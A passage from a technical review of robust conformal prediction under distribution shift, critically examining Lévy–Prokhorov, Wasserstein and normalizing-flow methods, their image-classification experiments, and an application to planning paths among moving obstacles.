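| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% (3.3) | 89.4% (72.2) | 93.5% (123.3) | 89.9% (80.1) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% (3.3) | 74.7% (151.4) | 84.0% (265.5) | 89.7% (338.6) |

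The weights recovered most of the lost coverage, and more than estimated density ratios, which reached only 48.2% at severity 5. But the weights gave too much coverage under mild corruption and too little under severe corruption. At severity 1, the second variant produced sets almost three times as large as necessary.

The results at severity 5 may also be worse than those in the table. The paper's breakdown by corruption type gives averages of 71.3% and 79.5% for the two variants, while the table gives 74.7% and 84.0%. In that breakdown, the second variant raised coverage under Gaussian noise from 6.9% to 66.2%.

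Correia and Louizos provide a correction for sampling error. With 300 examples from each distribution, it adds about 16 percentage points to the bound on the total gap if the bound is to hold with 90% probability. The corrected bound would still apply only to the average over all levels. They also derive a label-free bound for a single level, but report that it is loose and that minimizing it works less well than minimizing the average.

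### Coverage at each input

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, aiming for the target coverage at every input instead of on average. They train an invertible map that transforms test examples to resemble the calibration data, with one branch for the input and another for the label. At test time, the user transforms the input, constructs a prediction set for it, and maps that set back through the label branch.

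If a thermometer reads 0.05 degrees too high, the label branch only has to subtract 0.05. A fault that occurs only on windy days is harder to undo, because the label branch doesn't take the wind into account.

The theory behind the method gives little assurance. The bound on the coverage gap, averaged over test inputs, has the form

√(2κL) · (η · W_1 + ¼),

where W_1 now compares the distributions of input-label pairs, κ limits how fast the score changes with the label, and η is a constant that the theorem assumes to exist. With κ = L = 1, the bound is 35 percentage points even when the distance is zero. The ¼ comes from replacing √w with w + ¼. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, we can instead bound the gap by √(2κLη · W_1), which does go to zero. The assumption about η remains a problem. It fails if the optimal transport plan changes every input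 and the labels have also shifted.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine regression data sets with three sources each, including traffic, hospital and influenza data. They measured the largest deviation from 90% coverage in any slice of the inputs with at least a tenth of the test examples. Their method had the smallest deviation of the six they compared, but the basic version could produce large prediction sets. The coverage guarantee assumes that the map matches the two distributions exactly and that the prediction sets already have the right coverage at every calibration input, and neither assumption holds with finite data.

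### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled data | Unlabelled test inputs | Finite-sample guarantee of 1 − α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein penalty | several sources and a calibration set | yes, to estimate weights | no |
| Transport-based weights | one calibration set | yes, to learn weights | no |
| Branched flow | several sources and a calibration set | only the input to be predicted | no |
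| Fixed Lévy–Prokhorov ball | one calibration set | none | yes, if Q is in the ball |

Unlabelled test data can't fill the gap in the last column, because they carry no information about concept shift. The same 300 photographs could have labels that the model predicts well or labels that it always gets wrong. The user needs an assumption about the labels to rule out the second case.

Measurement can still replace part of the ball. Suppose the user knows the density ratio of the inputs, and the concept shift raises the score by more than ε for at most a fraction ρ of test examples. We can then apply the weighted conformal method at level 1 − α + ρ and add ε to its threshold. The weights account for the new inputs, so coverage would be at least 1 − α + ρ if the labels still followed the old relation. Pairing the old and new labels at each input shows that the concept shift lowers coverage by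 at most ρ, which leaves at least 1 − α. The radii ε and ρ now have to allow only for changes in the labels at a given input, and not for a change in the mix of children and adults at a clinic, for example.

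## What have experiments shown, and how were the radii chosen?

In experiments on images, the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold kept average coverage at 90% or more under shifts that pushed ordinary conformal prediction below that. However, Aolaritei and colleagues set the radii using information that a user normally lacks, either the true size of a simulated shift or labelled data from the test distribution. The results show that suitable radii exist but give little evidence about how to find them in advance.

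The tests used ImageNet, iWildCam (wildlife photographs in 182 classes), and MNIST (handwritten digits). The score was always −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label, and the target coverage was 90%.

### Noisy pixels and wrong labels

For MNIST and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on unaltered images and then corrupted the test data. They added independent random noise between −u and u to every colour channel of every pixel. They also gave a random fraction p of the test images the neighbouring label, so that a 3 might be labelled 4.

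The digit classifier was a small residual network, and the ImageNet classifier was a standard pretrained ResNet-152. The experiments rescaled all images by the mean and standard deviation of their pixel values. The paper doesn't specify whether the noise was added before or after this step. If it was added after, u = 1 means noise of up to one standard deviation, which is clearly visible in the images.

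The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold uses ρ = p and ε = 2u. It is the quantile of the calibration scores at a level of about 0.9 + p, plus 2u. Because the score is the negative log of a label's probability, adding ε to the threshold divides the lowest probability a label needs to enter the set by e^ε.

| p | u | Level of the calibration score | ε | Lowest admitted probability falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
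| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 61% of its value |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 2 | 14% |

The experiments compared the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold with the ordinary conformal threshold and the chi-square threshold of Cauchois and colleagues, over 30 random splits into calibration and test data. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as u and p grew, while both robust methods reached the target coverage in all settings. The two robust methods produced prediction sets of about the same size on ImageNet, but on MNIST the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller. The first version of the paper plots these results without tabulating them.

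### Why the chi-square sets were larger on MNIST

All three methods use the same model and score and differ only in the threshold. Raising the threshold can only increase coverage and enlarge the sets, so larger chi-square sets just mean that the chi-square threshold was higher than it had to be.

Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius by trial and error, separately for each combination of u and p. Cauchois and colleagues propose two ways of estimating the radius, but Aolaritei and colleagues judged that both required too much computation and relied on assumptions that were too restrictive. They report that coverage was so sensitive to the radius that they had difficulty finding one that gave small sets.

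The shape of the MNIST scores probably explains this. A good digit classifier is nearly certain about almost every image, so nearly all scores are close to zero and a few are large. Suppose 98% of the calibration scores are below 0.05 and the other 2% are spread evenly between 1 and 8. A chi-square ball can only change the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold. A radius of 0.33 requires the 0.98 quantile, which is still below 0.05. A radius of 0.41 requires the 0.983 quantile, which is 2.05, and a radius of 0.82 requires the 0.99 quantile, which is 4.5. Doubling the radius from 0.41 to 0.82 therefore lowers the minimum probability for including a label in the prediction set from 13% to 1%.

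With p = 0.05 and u = 1, the Lévy–Prokhorov method would take the 0.95 quantile, which is close to zero, and add 2. That threshold barely depends on the few large scores. It also limits each set to seven labels, because at most seven can each have a probability of 13% or more.

The same reasoning may explain why the chi-square results varied so much between splits. In this example, only about 20 of 1,000 calibration images have scores above 1, so a threshold taken from those scores changes with every new sample.

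The MNIST result is therefore evidence that adding a constant is a convenient way to reach a threshold in a region with few calibration scores. It doesn't show that the Lévy–Prokhorov ball describes the shift better, because the chi-square method would have returned nearly the same sets with a more carefully tuned radius and enough calibration data.

### Is k = 2 enough?

Setting ρ = p follows directly from the theory if we count every wrong label as a replaced point, as suggested earlier for categorical labels.

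The correction for ρ is also close to the smallest that works here. With p = 0.05, the method starts from a threshold that covers 95% of unaltered examples. If the set never contains the wrong label, random label errors reduce this coverage to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The other two settings give 90.1% and 90.2%. This leaves almost no margin, so ε alone must compensate for the pixel noise.

The theory gives ε = ku, where k is the Lipschitz constant of the score in the maximum norm. Aolaritei and colleagues note that one can estimate k from data but found the resulting bound rather loose, as bounds based on global Lipschitz constants often are. They used k = 2 instead, after finding that it gave enough coverage at every noise level they tried.

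Random noise also makes a small k sufficient, because its effects on different pixels largely cancel. Suppose the score is the sum of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, each multiplied by the same weight w. If an attacker raises every value by u, the score changes by 150,528wu. Independent uniform noise of the same maximum size typically changes it by only 224wu, so the attacker's effect is 672 times as large. For MNIST, with 784 values per image, it is about 48 times as large. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how much smaller the typical effect of noise can be than the worst case.

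The Lévy–Prokhorov ball around the data contains both the attacker's images and the randomly altered ones, but its guarantee covers them only if k is a valid Lipschitz constant. With k = 2, the experiments show adequate coverage for one kind of noise and two particular networks, but they don't guarantee it for every shift in which each pixel moves by at most u.

There is also no reason to expect k = 2 to suffice elsewhere. Doubling all the logits of a classifier would leave its first choice for each image unchanged but could double the steepest slope of −log p. The value of k also depends on the units used to measure the noise. If the standard deviation of the pixel values is about a quarter of their full range, k = 2 per standard deviation becomes k = 8 when we measure the noise as a fraction of that range.

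Aolaritei and colleagues point out that they used one value of k throughout, whereas the chi-square method needed a new radius for each shift. This is a fair advantage, since a rule that works at u = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 may well work in between. But they gave the rule the true values of u and p, and judged k = 2 by its coverage on shifted, labelled test data.

A user who can simulate the noise can choose ε without a Lipschitz constant. The user scores each labelled image before and after adding noise and counts how many scores rise by more than ε. If 20 out of 1,000 rise by more than 0.3, then ε = 0.3 accounts for the noise on the other 98% of images, and the user adds 0.02 to ρ for the rest, ignoring sampling error. Pairing each image's two scores gives a coupling, so it bounds the loss of coverage as before.

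But a user who knows the noise that well would find it easier to add it to the calibration images too. Calibration and test images are then exchangeable apart from the wrong labels, so the user needs ρ but not ε. The local radius ε is useful when the user knows roughly how large the noise will be but not what form it will take.

### Photographs from new cameras

The iWildCam experiment uses a naturally occurring shift. The model is a ResNet-50 that the data set's creators had already trained on photographs from certain camera positions. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on photographs from the same positions but different dates, and tested on the benchmark's shifted test set. The calibration and test sets differ in light, colours, camera angles, backgrounds, vegetation and the relative frequency of each animal.

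Because u and p have no true values here, Aolaritei and colleagues mapped coverage and average set size for all ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. Ordinary conformal prediction, where both radii are zero, has coverage below 90%. For the pairs of radii that give exactly 90%, the sets contain about 7 of the 182 classes on average. Larger radii raise coverage above the target and make the sets larger than necessary.

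Finding the line required the labels of the test photographs. A user who has those labels can calibrate on them directly, without either radius. The experiment therefore shows in hindsight which radii would have been best.

The figure of 7 classes also depends heavily on the classifier and the score. In the experiments of Correia and Louizos, described above, calibration on labelled iWildCam test data needed 51.6 classes per set for the same coverage. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because in both cases the right threshold was already known from the labels.

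### Why many pairs of radii give the same coverage

The prediction sets depend on ε and ρ only through the threshold, which is a calibration quantile plus ε. A smaller ε can therefore make up for a larger ρ. If a threshold t gives 90% coverage on the test data, so does every pair with

ε = t − Quant(0.9 + ρ; P).

Suppose the calibration scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the test data need a threshold of 3. The table shows four pairs that give this threshold.

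| ρ | Calibration quantile | ε | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2.41 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 2.53 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3 |

These pairs produce the same prediction set for every input, not just the same average coverage. Aolaritei and colleagues correctly advise choosing a pair on the 90% line to get the sharpest sets, but all pairs on the line give equally sharp sets.

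The line is the calibration quantile curve turned upside down, so its shape comes entirely from the calibration scores, and the test data determine only its height. Aolaritei and colleagues interpret the map as a transition from a regime in which local perturbations dominate the ambiguity set to one in which global perturbations do. This describes the balls correctly, but we can't tell from the line which kind of perturbation occurred in the photographs. The same line would result if every test score had risen a little or if a few had risen a lot, provided that 90% of the test scores ended up at or below the same threshold.

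The choice of pair on the line does matter for the next shift. In the table, the first pair guarantees 90% coverage if every score rises by up to 0.70, and the last guarantees it if 5% of the points change arbitrarily. A fixed threshold of 3 gives the user both guarantees, along with those for all the pairs in between.

Aolaritei and colleagues conclude that Lévy–Prokhorov balls can capture real-world shifts even when nobody knows in advance how much of the shift is local. Reaching 90% coverage doesn't establish this, because coverage can also be good for distributions far outside the ball. If the share of one animal in the photographs grew by ten percentage points, a ball around the data could need a ρ of 0.1 to contain the new distribution, for the same reason as in the clinic example, but the map only covers values up to 0.02.

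### Estimating the radii from scores

In the first version of their paper, which has no algorithm, Aolaritei and colleagues leave estimating ε and ρ to future work. A later version evidently contains a method, because *When Environments Shift* cites the paper's "Algorithm 1" for estimating a shift from sample trajectories. Aolaritei and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

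The coverage proof itself suggests one way to estimate the radii, derived here and not necessarily the same as theirs. The proof needs only F_Q(t + ε) ≥ F_P(t) − ρ. For each ε, the smallest ρ that satisfies this at every t is

ρ(ε) = largest value of F_P(t) − F_Q(t + ε) over all t.

With labelled examples from both distributions, we can replace the two CDFs by those of the samples and plot ρ(ε) as a curve.

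If the temperature errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 degree, the thermometer drifts by 0.05 degrees, and readings then fail on a random 3% of days, the formula gives ρ = 0.03 at ε = 0.05, as expected, and ρ = 0.0785 at ε = 0. Both pairs are valid descriptions of the shift. Their thresholds for 90% coverage are 0.980 and 0.9785, both close to the lowest threshold that would achieve it, about 0.978.

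The formula uses only intervals of low scores. The full Lévy–Prokhorov distance between two samples would overestimate the shift when ε is small. Two samples from the same continuous distribution share no values, so at ε = 0 the distance between them is 1.

Sampling error also affects the simpler formula. With 1,000 scores from each of two identical distributions, the estimate of ρ at ε = 0 averages about 0.028. At a 90% target, this takes up more than a quarter of the allowed 10% error rate, even though there is no shift. Calibrating directly on the 1,000 test scores would raise coverage above the target by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Estimated radii are therefore most useful when the user measures past shifts and assumes that the next one will be no larger.

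### Planning a path among moving obstacles

A general search of preprints up to October 2026 found one application of this approach outside image classification. *When Environments Shift* applies robust conformal prediction to a vehicle that must avoid other moving agents. The search did not look specifically for work on language models.

At each step, the vehicle predicts where the other agents will be over the next few steps and draws a region around each prediction. It plans a path that avoids all the regions, makes the first move, and then predicts and plans again. If every region contains its agent throughout the run and the planner always finds a path, there is no collision.

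Each prediction error is divided by a scale suited to it, and the score for a run is the largest scaled error over all agents, times and prediction horizons. A single threshold therefore applies to the whole run, so 90% coverage means that in 90% of runs no agent ever leaves its region.

The shift comes from conditions such as traffic density or visibility, and the researchers assume the vehicle can observe some summary of them. They train a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce prediction errors typical of any given value of the summary. The vehicle calibrates on these synthetic errors, so the robust correction only has to account for the difference between synthetic and real errors. That difference should be smaller than the one between errors under the old and new conditions, so the prediction regions can be smaller too.

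A test of this idea used ORCA, a simulator of agents that steer around one another, with one vehicle and two obstacles in a two-lane corridor. In the original environment, the obstacles head for points in their starting lanes. In the ten test environments, they move slightly faster and head for goals near the middle of the corridor or, later in the sequence, increasingly far across it. Five of these environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were held out. The vehicle summarized the conditions by the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

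The study compares four ways of setting the regions, again with a 90% target.

| Calibration data | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | none | frequent safety violations with a fixed plan |
| Synthetic errors for the observed conditions | none | some safety violations with a fixed plan |
| Synthetic errors for the observed conditions | W_∞ radius estimated from test data | near-perfect safety and target coverage in all ten environments |
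| Synthetic errors for the observed conditions | radius from a bound on the diffusion model's error | near-perfect safety and target coverage in all ten environments |

A "fixed plan" is one the vehicle makes at the start and never revises. When the vehicle could replan at each step, collisions became rarer even where coverage was poor, because it could react to obstacles that had left their regions. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the regions are valid.

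The second row supports using a robust correction even when the calibration data resemble the test data. The synthetic errors were closest to the real ones when the model received the right value of the summary, but still not close enough to ensure safety without a correction.

The study's theory allows Lévy–Prokhorov and f-divergence balls, but both corrected versions in the experiments use a W_∞ ball, which is the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0. The experiments therefore don't test the global radius ρ.

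It may also be the wrong choice when the radius comes from a small sample. Suppose an obstacle swerves violently in one run out of a hundred. A sample of 50 runs has a 60% chance of containing no such run, and the estimated W_∞ radius would then be far too small. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.01 would allow for these runs however violent the swerves were.

The radius in the last row has a weaker basis than the results suggest. The theorem behind it bounds W_2 between the real and synthetic errors, but the experiment uses that bound as a W_∞ radius. Since W_2 can be much smaller than W_∞, the shift may lie outside the W_∞ ball of that radius. The theorem also covers only one agent's error at one time, whereas the score is the largest of many errors, and its distribution depends on how often they are large together.

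For conditions with no data of their own, the researchers propose combining test data from the most similar conditions they have seen and estimating the radius from those. This is a practical way to choose a radius before deployment, and it works if the diffusion model's error changes smoothly from one set of conditions to another. If an obstacle behaved in a new way at the same average sideways speed, the conditions would be classed as similar to earlier ones, and the radius would not account for the new behavior.

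The method is also slow for a moving vehicle. Planning alone takes about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors for calibration, the time per step stays below half a second. The researchers consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advances every eighth of a second, so a computation that took the full half second would last four simulation steps.
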